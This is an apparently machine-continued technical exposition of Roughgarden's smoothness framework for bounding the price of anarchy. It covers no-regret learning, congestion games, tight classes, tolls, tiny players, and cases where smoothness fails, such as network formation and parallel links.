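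The second line works only because $s^*$ does not depend on the profile that $\sigma$ happens to produce. A player in a coarse correlated equilibrium can't gain by committing to one fixed strategy, but might gain a lot from a switch tailored to what the others are doing. In the game with four players and six resources, pure equilibria are optimal because anyone who shares a resource can move to an empty one. When all four choose at random, nobody can commit in advance to an empty resource, so the price of anarchy rises to 3/2. A smoothness proof never uses a switch that depends on what the others are doing, so the bounds of 5/2 for affine congestion games and 2 for valid utility games hold for all four kinds of equilibrium.

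### From equilibrium to repeated play

Now let the players meet for $T$ rounds and produce the profiles $s^1, \dots, s^T$. Write

$$\delta_i(s^t) = C_i(s^t) - C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^t)$$

for the amount that player $i$ would have saved in round $t$ by playing $s_i^*$. It is negative if the switch would have hurt. Adding up the players' costs and applying smoothness gives

$$C(s^t) = \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^t) + \sum_i \delta_i(s^t) \le \lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot C(s^t) + \sum_i \delta_i(s^t),$$

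and therefore

$$C(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu} \sum_i \delta_i(s^t).$$

This inequality holds in every round, however the players behave. Low regret matters only when we average over the rounds. Player $i$'s average saving from $s_i^*$ can't exceed its average saving from the best fixed strategy, which is its regret $r_i$. So

$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T C(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu} \sum_i r_i.$$

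In an affine congestion game with $k$ players who each have average regret $r$, the average social cost is at most $2.5$ times the optimum plus $1.5kr$. For example, if 50 drivers each have an average regret of 0.01 and the optimal social cost is 20, their average social cost is at most $50 + 0.75 = 50.75$.

The players don't need to know $s^*$, because a player with low regret does nearly as well as any fixed strategy would have done, including $s_i^*$. They also don't need to use the same algorithm, or any algorithm at all, as long as their regret ends up low.

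Bounds of this type predate the smoothness framework. In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) found that the worst-case ratio for no-regret play equals the ordinary price of anarchy in many of the games they studied. They also allowed for "Byzantine" players, who may act irrationally or maliciously.

The guarantee applies to the average, and a single round can be much worse. When the four players choose among six resources at random, their expected social cost is 6, against an optimum of 4. In about one round in 216, all four choose the same resource and the social cost is 16. No round can have a social cost below the optimum, so an average of 2.5 times the optimum allows as many as one round in six to reach ten times the optimum.

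The four players who cycle through 72 outcomes with zero regret show that play also need not converge. It does converge in some games, such as the road networks discussed in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If all the drivers minimise their regret, the overall traffic approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Players who settle for nearly the best

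A driver may not bother to change routes to save a minute. Call $s$ an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if each player's cost is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times what it would be after any switch:

$$C_i(s) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, C_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } s_i' \in S_i.$$

Putting this condition into the three-line proof gives

$$C(s) \le (1+\varepsilon) \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le (1+\varepsilon)\big(\lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot C(s)\big),$$

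so the ratio to the optimum is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1 - \mu(1+\varepsilon)},$$

provided $\mu(1+\varepsilon) < 1$. Taking expectations extends the bound to approximate coarse correlated equilibria.

For affine congestion games, the pair $(5/3, 1/3)$ gives $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$. The bound is about 2.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 5 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. (Roughgarden's example has $5 - 5\varepsilon$ in the numerator, which must be a slip, since the bound would then improve as the players got more careless.)

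The pair that gives the best bound for exact equilibria is not the best for larger $\varepsilon$. Affine congestion games are also $(2, 1/4)$-smooth, which gives a bound of $8(1+\varepsilon)/(3-\varepsilon)$. This is lower than the first pair's bound once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3. At $\varepsilon = 1$, where players tolerate costs up to twice as high as necessary, it is 8 instead of 10. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the first pair gives no bound, while the second gives 24. Christodoulou and colleagues found how to choose the pair for each $\varepsilon$ so that the bound is tight.

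### Equilibrium against a planner with twice the traffic

We can also keep the players at an exact equilibrium and give the planner a harder problem. Suppose the planner must serve $\ell$ copies of every player. Let $\hat{C}$ be the lowest social cost of this larger game. In the planner's solution the $\ell$ copies of player $i$ may use $\ell$ different strategies, and at an equilibrium $s$ of the original game, player $i$ doesn't want to switch to any of them. Adding up all $k\ell$ of these inequalities and applying smoothness gives

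$$\ell \cdot C(s) \le \lambda \cdot \hat{C} + \mu \cdot C(s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{\ell - \mu}\, \hat{C}.$$

The smoothness inequality here has to compare outcomes of two games with different numbers of players. Affine congestion games satisfy it with the usual parameters, because the lemma about whole numbers holds for any two loads on a resource. With $\ell = 2$ the factor is $\frac{5/3}{2 - 1/3} = 1$, so the cost of an equilibrium is at most the cost of the best plan for twice as many players.

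In the three-player game whose price of anarchy is 5/2, the bad equilibrium costs 7.5 and the optimum costs 3. With two copies of each player, the optimum puts two users on each of the six resources and costs 12, which is more than 7.5. The ordinary price of anarchy would give a weaker guarantee. Doubling the players at least doubles the optimal cost in a congestion game, so the 5/2 bound implies only that an equilibrium of the original game costs at most 5/4 of the optimum with twice as many players.

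In payoff games, the extra players are added to the equilibrium rather than the optimum, since more players can create more welfare. For valid utility games, an equilibrium with $\ell$ copies of each player comes within a factor of $1 + 1/\ell$ of the original optimum. This factor is 3/2 with two copies and stays above 1 for any number of copies. In a variant of the crowding game, resource 1 is worth $k\ell$ in total and every other resource is worth 1. All $k\ell$ players can choose resource 1 and get 1 each, for a total welfare of $k\ell$, while the $k$ original players could have achieved $k\ell + k - 1$ by spreading out.

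### Best responses, one player at a time

In best-response dynamics, a simpler model of how players adapt, one player at a time switches to whichever strategy is best against the others' current strategies. These dynamics do not have the same guarantee as no-regret play. Mirrokni and Vetta found valid utility games, with arbitrarily many players, in which best-response dynamics visit only outcomes with $1/k$ of the optimal welfare, while no-regret players would lose at most a factor of 2 in the long run.

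The two results are compatible because a best response is best only against what the others are doing at that moment, and it may be a poor choice after they move. Players can therefore best-respond at every turn and still accumulate a lot of regret. The extension theorem implies that some players in these games do.

To get a positive result, Roughgarden considered games with a potential $\Phi$, which falls by exactly the amount a player saves by switching strategies. He assumed that $\Phi$ is positive and never exceeds the social cost, as in congestion games where every resource has a positive cost. He also assumed that the player with the most to gain always moves next.

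Let $\Delta(s) = \sum_i \delta_i(s)$ be the total that the players would save by switching to $s^*$ one at a time. Call an outcome bad if $\Delta(s) \ge \varepsilon(1-\mu)\,C(s)$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If an outcome is not bad, the per-round inequality from the repeated-play proof gives

$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{(1-\mu)(1-\varepsilon)}\, C(s^*).$$

So it is enough to show that there are few bad outcomes. In a bad outcome the players' average saving is at least $\varepsilon(1-\mu)\,C(s)/k$, and the player who moves saves at least that much. Because $\Phi \le C$, the move cuts the potential by at least a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\mu)/k$ of its current value. The potential never rises and can't fall below its minimum $\Phi_{\min}$, so from a starting value of $\Phi_0$ the number of bad outcomes is at most

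$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon(1-\mu)} \ln \frac{\Phi_0}{\Phi_{\min}}.$$

In an affine congestion game with 100 players, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a starting potential 1,000 times the minimum, at most about 10,400 outcomes are bad, and all the others cost at most 2.78 times the optimum. Reaching an equilibrium could take exponentially many moves.

Bad outcomes can follow good ones, because a player who lowers their own cost can raise the social cost. In affine congestion games, though, the social cost is at most $2\Phi$, so once the players have reached a good outcome, the social cost of any later outcome is at most twice the bound for good outcomes.

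Choosing the mover at random also works, with a somewhat larger number of moves and a small chance of failure. Some restriction on the order is necessary because, under an arbitrary order, the players may need exponentially many moves to reach any outcome with a useful guarantee, even with affine costs.

### How fast do learners reach the bound?

How quickly no-regret players approach the smoothness bound depends on how quickly their regret falls. Against arbitrary opponents, no algorithm can guarantee average regret that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. But players in a game often face other learners, who change their strategies gradually, so the next round is partly predictable.

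Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, exploited this with "optimistic" algorithms. The simplest of them count the latest round twice, as a forecast of the next one. Each player's total regret over $T$ rounds is then at most

$$\alpha + \beta \sum_t (\text{change in } i\text{'s payoffs})^2 - \gamma \sum_t (\text{change in } i\text{'s strategy})^2,$$

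where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the algorithm and its step size. The payoffs of player $i$'s strategies change only when other players change theirs. If the steps are small enough, adding the bounds for all players makes the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, and only the $\alpha$'s remain. The sum of the players' total regrets therefore stays below a constant however long they play, and average welfare reaches the smoothness bound at a rate of $1/T$. With $d$ strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, one version keeps the sum below $2k(k-1)\ln d$, or about 415 for ten players with ten strategies each.

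This analysis requires each player to observe the expected payoff of every strategy, averaged over the other players' randomisation. Real players rarely know the others' probabilities, and computing the expectation is generally intractable when there are many players. Regret measured with expected costs can also differ from regret measured with realised costs, even in a small game. Suppose two players each choose one of two bins, and each player's cost is the number of players in their bin. If both start by flipping a fair coin, the two bins have equal expected costs, so optimistic learners who see only expected costs flip coins forever and have no regret in expectation. But their realised costs depend on the flips, and their average regret measured with those costs still fluctuates on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

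Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, got around this by accepting a slightly worse constant. They required only that each player's total cost satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon) \cdot (\text{own cost}) \le (\text{cost of any fixed strategy}) + \frac{A}{\varepsilon}.$$

Ordinary multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, meets this condition with $A = \ln d$ when its learning rate is $\varepsilon$. The smoothness proof then gives an average social cost of at most

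$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}\, C(s^*) + \frac{k \ln d}{T\,\varepsilon\,(1-\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

In an affine congestion game with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the constant rises from 2.5 to 2.7. For ten players with ten strategies each and individual costs scaled to between 0 and 1, the second term is about 0.075 after 10,000 rounds. Players only need to see what each strategy would have cost against the others' actual moves. A different algorithm works even for players who see only the cost of their own move, with $A$ of order $d \log T$.

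A constant sum of regrets does not limit each player's regret to a constant. An adaptive player can do better than every fixed strategy, and their very negative regret can offset another player's large positive regret. This matters because the largest individual regret determines how closely play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium. Syrgkanis and colleagues could show only that each player's average regret falls at a rate of $T^{-3/4}$.

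In 2026 several papers proved that each player's total regret can also stay below a constant. Two concurrent papers, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026), used more elaborate forecasts of the next round. The bound in the former has a factor of $2^{112}$, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$. When costs lie between 0 and 1, total regret can't exceed the number of rounds, so this bound is informative only for games with more rounds than that.

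*A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) showed that the total regret of the plain optimistic version of Hedge grows at most in proportion to $\log T$. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) then bounded the regret by a constant that does not depend on $T$, though the proof gives no value for that constant. Dagan and colleagues found games in which the constant is exponential in the number of players times the number of strategies.

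*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) avoids the blow-up with step sizes that adapt during play. Its algorithm slows a player's learning when the player is doing unusually well, which keeps the game predictable for everyone else. Each player's total regret is then at most $5120\sqrt{k}\,\ln d$. For ten players with ten strategies each, this bound is about 37,000, so it improves on the standard guarantee of $\sqrt{(T \ln d)/2}$ for ordinary Hedge only after more than a billion rounds.

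These results add little to what was known about average welfare in 2015, because the smoothness bound depends on the regrets only through their sum. Multiplying Ha and Luo's bound by $k$ gives a limit on that sum, but this limit is lower than the 2015 one only in games with more than six million players.

### When the players or the game keep changing

Everything so far assumes a fixed set of players in a fixed game. If a new driver with a different destination replaces an old one, the optimal plan $s^*$ changes, and the proof no longer has a single strategy $s_i^*$ to compare each player with.

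Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, studied games in which each player leaves after every round with probability $p$ and an arbitrary newcomer takes their place. One replacement can change the whole optimal plan. For example, when a planner assigns items to bidders, a new bidder may take an item from someone who then takes another bidder's item, and so on through the population. Even players who learn well can't keep up with an optimal plan that changes this much.

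Lykouris and colleagues therefore compared the players with a plan that is only nearly optimal but changes little from round to round. They also assumed that players have low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, not just the whole history. For some games, a greedy algorithm produces a stable plan because each new player affects only a few others. For other games they used differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. A differentially private algorithm's output hardly depends on any one person, so the resulting plan rarely changes much when one player replaces another.

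In large affine congestion games, the average cost stays close to 5/2 times the optimum even if a fraction $1/\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ of the players changes every round, where $\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ is a power of $\log k$. A simpler approach is to announce every change and have all players restart learning, but this keeps regret to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum only if at most about $\varepsilon^2$ players are replaced per round in the whole population, or one every 100 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

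Using a greedy algorithm to keep the plan stable weakens the guarantee when the algorithm is only roughly optimal. In auctions where each bidder wants one item, the algorithm loses up to a factor of 2, and the overall guarantee is close to 4. Foster and colleagues later showed that players can cope with faster turnover by using Hedge with a little random noise. The noise keeps Hedge from nearly abandoning strategies that did badly in the past.

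The game can also change while the players stay the same. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) gives an example with two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. In the first half of the season, customers care little about price, and charging 2 is better whatever the other seller does. In the second half, customers become more sensitive to price, and charging 1 is better. Crippa and colleagues simulated sellers who use a standard no-regret algorithm. Play approached the equilibrium of the first half but failed to reach the new one after the change. A learner that gives every past round equal weight is still influenced by the first half of the season, when the high price was better.

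Crippa and colleagues instead required players to have low regret against sequences of strategies that can switch only a limited number of times. If the game changes rarely enough, some algorithms that meet this requirement track the coarse correlated equilibria of the successive games, and in smooth games they can guarantee more welfare than ordinary no-regret play. If the game never changes, the stricter requirement does not improve the worst case, because players who meet it can still end up at any coarse correlated equilibrium.

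## When is a smoothness bound the best possible one?

A smoothness proof uses the equilibrium condition only once per player, and only for switches to a fixed plan. Dropping these restrictions can't give a smaller bound for pure equilibria in affine congestion games, because a game with three players already has a pure equilibrium whose total cost is 5/2 times the optimum. Roughgarden proved that no method of proof can improve on the best smoothness bound for congestion games with any other set of cost functions either.

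### Tight classes

Take a class of cost games and collect every pair $(\lambda, \mu)$, with $\mu < 1$, for which all the games in the class are smooth. The class is tight if

$$\sup_{G} \rho(G) = \inf_{(\lambda,\mu)} \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu},$$

where $\rho(G)$ is the price of anarchy of the game $G$ for pure equilibria and $G$ ranges over the games that have one. By the three-line proof, the left side never exceeds the right. Roughgarden likens the equality to duality in linear programming, where every feasible solution of a minimisation problem gives an upper bound on a matching maximisation problem, and the best solutions of the two problems have the same value.

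In a tight class, all four kinds of equilibrium have the same worst-case ratio. Moving from pure to mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can only raise the ratio, and the extension theorem limits it to the right side of the equation. Pure equilibria in a tight class already reach that limit, so the other three can't be worse. Any upper bound for the pure equilibria of a tight class therefore also applies to no-regret play, even if its proof doesn't use smoothness.

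Even in a tight class, a single game's price of anarchy can be below the bound and can differ between kinds of equilibrium. In the game with four players and six resources, it is 1 for pure equilibria and 3/2 for the other three kinds, both below the class's bound of 5/2. A class can also be tight without containing a game that reaches the bound exactly. The crowding games make the class of valid utility games tight because their ratio approaches 2.

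### One inequality for each pair of loads

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be any set of nonnegative cost functions that never decrease as the load grows. The theorem is that the class of all congestion games with cost functions from $\mathcal{C}$ is tight. The class places no limit on players' strategies. The proof uses this freedom to build worst-case games, and the class can stop being tight if, for example, each player may use only one resource.

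The upper bound follows the proof for affine costs. If $x$ players use a resource now and $x^*$ use it in the plan, the game is smooth whenever

$$c(x+1)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x$$

for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and all integers $x \ge 0$ and $x^* \ge 1$, since adding this up over the resources gives the smoothness inequality. The strategies have dropped out of the problem, and only pairs of loads remain.

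Resources that nobody uses in the plan need a separate check. They add nothing to the left side of the smoothness inequality and $\mu\, c(x)\,x$ to the right, so we need $\mu \ge 0$. This follows from the inequality with $x^* = 1$ and $x = n$. Because costs never decrease, that case implies $\mu \ge (1-\lambda)/n$, and $n$ can be as large as we like.

No pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ works if a resource is free for $z$ users but not for $z + 1$, because $x = x^* = z$ would require $z\,c(z+1) \le 0$. The loss in such games is indeed unlimited, as a three-player example shows. Each player has a small strategy of two resources and a large one of three, and each resource is free for a single user but costs each user 1 when shared. If everyone plays large, each player shares two of its resources and pays 2. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to its small strategy would share both resources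 in it and still pay 2. If everyone played small, no one would pay anything.

### The half-plane picture

For fixed $c$, $x$ and $x^*$, the inequality is linear in $\lambda$ and $\mu$, so the pairs $(\lambda, \mu)$ that satisfy it form a half-plane. The pairs that satisfy every inequality form the intersection of these half-planes.

The pairs that give the same bound $\rho$ lie on a line too, $\lambda = \rho(1-\mu)$. Every such line passes through the point $(0, 1)$ and crosses the $\lambda$-axis at $\rho$. Lowering $\rho$ rotates the line around $(0,1)$, and the best bound is the smallest $\rho$ for which the line still touches the allowed region. Because the region has straight edges, the line usually touches it at a corner where two constraint lines cross.

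With $c(x) = x$ and at most two users per resource, there are six constraints:

| $x$ | $x^*$ | Constraint | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\lambda \ge 1$ | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | $4\lambda \ge 2$ | No |
| 1 | 1 | $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | $4\lambda + \mu \ge 4$ | No |
| 2 | 1 | $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$ | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | $4\lambda + 4\mu \ge 6$ | No |

The other three constraints follow from $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ and $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$. Along the line $\lambda + \mu = 2$, the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ equals $1 + \frac{1}{1-\mu}$, which falls as $\mu$ falls. Along $\lambda + 4\mu = 3$, it equals $4 - \frac{1}{1-\mu}$, which rises as $\mu$ falls. The lowest bound is therefore 5/2, at the point $(5/3, 1/3)$ where the lines cross. The pairs $(3/2, 1/2)$ and $(2, 1/4)$ lie on the two edges that meet at this point and give weaker bounds of 3 and 8/3.

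Higher loads add infinitely many constraints, but the lemma about whole numbers shows that $(5/3, 1/3)$ satisfies all of them, so the best bound stays at 5/2.

### From the corner to a worst-case game

The two constraints that meet at the corner can also be used to build a worst-case game. Each specifies a cost function and a pair of loads, $x$ in the bad equilibrium and $x^*$ in the optimum. Here the pairs $(x, x^*)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$.

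A pair of loads, $x$ and $x^*$, can be turned into a game by arranging resources in a circle, with as many players as resources. In the bad outcome, each player takes $x$ consecutive resources, starting from its own position. In the good outcome, it takes the $x^*$ resources just before that position. By symmetry, every resource has $x$ users in the bad outcome and $x^*$ in the good one.

Neither pair is enough on its own. With $x = 2$ and $x^* = 1$, each player's cost is 4 in the bad outcome and 1 in the good one, but the bad outcome is not an equilibrium because a player could lower their cost to 3 by switching. With $x = x^* = 1$, switching would raise a player's cost from 1 to 2, so the outcome is an equilibrium, but its cost is no higher than the optimum.

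So we give each player a strategy that covers both cycles, and halve all the costs. Switching away from the bad outcome would now save $\tfrac12$ on the crowded cycle and add $\tfrac12$ on the other, so no player gains by switching. This is the earlier three-player game with a ratio of 5/2, where $u_0, u_1, u_2$ form the uncrowded cycle and $v_0, v_1, v_2$ form the crowded one.

In general, the cycles get weights $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$ that make staying and switching equally expensive:

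$$\eta\, c_1(x_1)x_1 + (1-\eta)\, c_2(x_2)x_2 = \eta\, c_1(x_1+1)x_1^* + (1-\eta)\, c_2(x_2+1)x_2^*.$$

Let $A$ be a player's cost in the bad outcome and $A^*$ its cost in the good one. The left side is $A$, and the right side is $\lambda A^* + \mu A$ because both constraints hold with equality at the corner. Equating the two sides gives a ratio $A/A^*$ of exactly $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. If $\mathcal{C}$ does not contain the weighted cost functions, we can use several copies of each resource instead of weights and bring the ratio as close to the bound as we like. Roughgarden handles unlimited loads and infinite sets of cost functions by taking limits of the finite case.

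The same method works for $c(x) = x^2$. The best corner is $(\lambda, \mu) = (115/19, 7/19)$, where the constraints $\lambda + 8\mu \ge 9$, from $x = 2$ and $x^* = 1$, and $\lambda + 27\mu \ge 16$, from $x = 3$ and $x^* = 1$, meet. The bound there is $115/12$, or about 9.58. The worst-case game has four players, and the cycle with two users per resource has weight $11/12$. Each player's cost is $\tfrac{11}{12} \cdot 8 + \tfrac{1}{12} \cdot 27 = \tfrac{115}{12}$ in the bad equilibrium and 1 in the optimum.

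A worst-case game generally needs both cycles, because the smoothness inequality holds with equality only if the loads on every resource match a constraint at the corner, and usually only two constraints meet there. One cycle is enough only in special cases, such as when a constraint at the corner already makes staying and switching cost the same, or when the cost grows as fast as the factorial, $c(x) = x!$. For example, suppose four players each choose between their own resource and the other three players' resources. If they all choose the other three, each pays $3 \cdot 3! = 18$, and switching would cost $4! = 24$. The optimum costs each player 1, so the ratio is 18, and it grows without limit as we add players and resources.

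Considering only road networks would not lower the bound, because a ring road with traffic in both directions can reproduce any of these two-cycle games if some links are free.

### When players pay tolls

With tolls, the players' costs add up to more than the social cost, which counts only delay. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, showed that the ordinary smoothness bound is then no longer exact. They replaced the smoothness inequality with

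$$\sum_{i=1}^k \big[C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - C_i(s)\big] + C(s) \le \lambda \cdot C(s^*) + \mu \cdot C(s).$$

At an equilibrium no term in square brackets is negative, so $C(s)$ is at most the left side and the bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ follows as before. Without tolls, the costs $C_i(s)$ sum to $C(s)$ and the inequality reduces to ordinary smoothness. Chandan and colleagues proved that the new bound is exact for congestion games with tolls, and that a linear program with two variables computes it for any given maximum number of players. The program's solution again generally lies where two lines cross, and these lines also determine a worst-case game.

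For example, suppose each driver pays a toll equal to the delay they cause to others. On a road where $x$ drivers each have delay $x$, the toll is $x - 1$, because each driver adds 1 to the delay of the other $x - 1$. The best pair for the new inequality is $(3, 0)$, which gives a bound of 3, higher than the 5/2 without tolls. The three-player game reaches this bound if the resources $u_i$ have delay $x/3$ and the resources $v_i$ have delay $2x/3$. When everyone plays large, each player's delay plus tolls is $13/3$, and switching would give the same total. The delay alone is 3 per player, compared with 1 at the optimum.

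### Games with tiny players

When each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, the "+1" disappears, as it did in the proof of the 4/3 bound for affine costs. The constraint becomes

$$c(x)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x$$

for all nonnegative real numbers $x$ and $x^*$.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, used a picture to show that affine costs satisfy this constraint with $(1, 1/4)$. Draw the cost of a road as a straight line that rises with its load. The total cost on the road at equilibrium is the area of a rectangle with width $x$ and height $c(x)$. If the optimal load $x^*$ is smaller, the quantity $(c(x) - c(x^*))\,x^*$ is the area of a smaller rectangle in the top left corner, above the cost line. This rectangle fits inside the triangle between the cost line and the top of the large rectangle,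 and it covers at most half of that triangle. The triangle in turn covers at most half of the large rectangle. Therefore

$$c(x)\,x^* = c(x^*)\,x^* + \big(c(x) - c(x^*)\big)x^* \le c(x^*)\,x^* + \tfrac14\, c(x)\,x.$$

If $x^*$ is at least $x$, the difference in costs is zero or negative and the inequality is immediate.

The earlier example, a choice between a road with a constant cost and one whose cost equals its load, also has a ratio of 4/3 when the drivers are tiny, so the bound can't be improved. For tiny players, two-road networks are the worst case for almost any set of cost functions, so worst-case examples don't need cycles.

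With tiny players, there is also only one parameter to find, because one of the best pairs has $\lambda = 1$ as long as some cost function in the set is positive at zero load. The best $\mu$ is the largest share of the big rectangle that the small one can cover. According to Roughgarden, this is why early work on tiny players did not suggest a framework with two parameters. The bound for quadratic costs is 1.626, compared with 9.58 for players of ordinary size. For polynomials of degree $d$, the bound grows in proportion to $d/\ln d$, compared with exponentially in $d$ for players of ordinary size.

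In a game with tiny players, the extension theorem adds nothing, because all the coarse correlated equilibria have the same cost. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett proved in *Routing Without Regret* that if all drivers have low enough regret, then on most days almost all of them take a route nearly as fast as the fastest available.

How low the regret must be depends on how steeply delays rise. Suppose one road has no delay until it carries a third of the traffic, another has none until it carries two thirds, and beyond those points a little more traffic raises the delay to 1. Splitting the traffic in those proportions would delay nobody. But drivers could overload one road one day and the other the next, so each driver is delayed on about half the days. Always taking the same road would have been no better, so their regret is close to zero.

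A bound that is exact for a class can still be far too high for the games that arise in practice. Transport engineers usually model delay with polynomials of degree 4, for which the worst case is 2.151. Correa and colleagues cite simulations of realistic road networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15. The ratio is lower partly because driving takes time even on an empty road. If the travel time on each empty road is at least a fraction $\eta$ of its travel time at equilibrium, the bound falls from $1/(1-\mu)$ to $1/(1-(1-\eta)\mu)$. In Los Angeles, the most congested US city in the data they used, congestion multiplied travel times by 1.75. If that were the largest increase on any road, the bound would be about 1.30.

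### Players who may not turn up

*Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) connects the bounds of 4/3 and 5/2. In its model, each player takes part with probability $p$, and both the players and the planner must choose routes before knowing who will turn up. If $x$ players have chosen a road, each of them who turns up expects a load of $1 + p(x-1)$, counting itself. A player who switched to that road would expect a load of $1 + px$, which is higher by $p$, whereas the difference would be 1 if everyone were certain to take part.

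With affine costs, the price of anarchy is exactly 4/3 for $p$ up to 1/4. From about $p = 0.377$ it is

$$1 + p + \frac{p^2}{1+p},$$

which reaches 5/2 at $p = 1$, and a third formula covers the gap between the two ranges. The three-player game, with the costs on its crowded cycle multiplied by $p$, attains the bound in the upper range. For small $p$, the ratio gets close to 4/3 only when there are many players, and with a fixed number of players it tends to 1 as $p$ goes to zero.

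Uncertainty about who will take part can therefore reduce the worst-case loss even when the expected traffic stays the same. The loss can reach a factor of 5/2 with three players who are certain to take part, but is at most 5/3 with six players who each take part with probability 1/2.

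## Where does the smoothness argument fail, and what repairs exist?

A smoothness proof has to bound players' costs in outcomes where one player follows $s^*$ while everyone else stays at $s$. This is easy in a congestion game, because one player adds at most one user to any resource. In other games, such an outcome can cost far more than either $s$ or $s^*$. Then the smoothness inequality either fails for every $\lambda$ and $\mu$ or holds only for pairs that give a poor bound.

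### Networks that fall apart

Roughgarden's first example of where the smoothness argument fails is network formation. The players are the nodes of a network, and each chooses which others to link to. A link forms if either end pays for it. A player's cost is the price of the links it pays for plus its distances to all the others, so it is infinite if the player can't reach someone.

Suppose links are expensive enough that the cheapest network is a star, with one player in the middle linked to each of the others. The player in the middle, who pays for every link, is player 1 in $s$ and player 2 in $s^*$. Both outcomes have the same finite cost. But player 1 buys nothing in $s^*$, so if player 1 alone switches from its strategy in $s$ to its strategy in $s^*$, no links remain and its cost is infinite. No finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ can therefore satisfy the smoothness inequality.

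Picking a different optimal $s^*$ doesn't help. A star of $n$ players has $n-1$ links, so at least one player buys none, and we can let $s$ be the star in which that player buys every link. Checking only equilibria doesn't help either, because $s$ is an equilibrium. Player 1 can't drop a link without losing contact with someone, and the others are already at most two steps from everyone.

Researchers have still bounded the price of anarchy for pure equilibria in many such games. In their proofs, each player's switch depends on the other players' equilibrium links, so it can be chosen to avoid cutting anyone off. These bounds can't extend to coarse correlated equilibria without loss, because in most network formation models the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is strictly worse than the worst pure one.

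### Parallel links

The second failure occurs in games where all costs are finite. Every player picks one link from the same set of parallel links, and costs are affine. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is exactly 4/3, but no smoothness proof can show this.

To see why, take $n$ players and $n$ identical links whose cost equals their load. The best plan puts one player on each link, at a cost of 1 each. If every player instead picks a link uniformly at random, a player's expected cost is

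$$1 + \frac{n-1}{n} = 2 - \frac1n.$$

Every link has this same expected cost, so no player gains by favouring one, and this is a mixed equilibrium. A smoothness bound would have to cover it, by the extension theorem. The ratio is already 3/2 with two players, and it approaches 2 as $n$ grows, so no smoothness bound for parallel links can be below 2. The class is therefore not tight. (First-price auctions between bidders with independent values are another case where smoothness is not exact.)

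A direct proof of the 4/3 bound shows which step smoothness forbids. Let $s$ be a pure equilibrium with $x$ players on some link, and let the optimal plan put $x^*$ players there. Since the players are interchangeable, we can decide who goes where in the plan after seeing $s$. We leave as many players as possible on the link they already use. If $x \ge x^*$, nobody joins the link, and the players assigned to it pay $x^*c(x)$ between them. If $x < x^*$, the present users stay and $x^* - x$ others consider joining, so the total is $x\,c(x) + (x^*-x)\,c(x+1)$. In both cases the total is at most

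$$c(x^*)\,x^* + \tfrac14\, c(x)\,x.$$

The first case follows from the inequality for drivers who are each a negligible part of the traffic. In the second, with $c(x) = x$, the claim reduces to $(x^* - x/2)^2 \ge x^* - x$. This holds because $x^* - x$ is a whole number and so is at most its square. The claim still holds when the cost includes a constant term. Summing over the links gives $C(s) \le C(s^*) + \tfrac14 C(s)$, so the bound is 4/3.

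The plan in this proof depends on $s$. When players choose links at random, no single assignment leaves most of them on the links they chose, so the argument fails.

### What exactly does a smoothness bound cover?

On parallel links, smoothness gives too high a bound for pure equilibria because the same bound must hold for mixed ones. In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden identified the full set of distributions that a smoothness bound covers, which is larger than the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

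Their argument starts by rearranging the smoothness inequality and dividing it by $1-\mu$. With $p = \lambda/(1-\mu)$ and $z = 1/(1-\mu)$, it becomes

$$p\,C(s^*) + z\Big[C(s) - \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})\Big] \ge C(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

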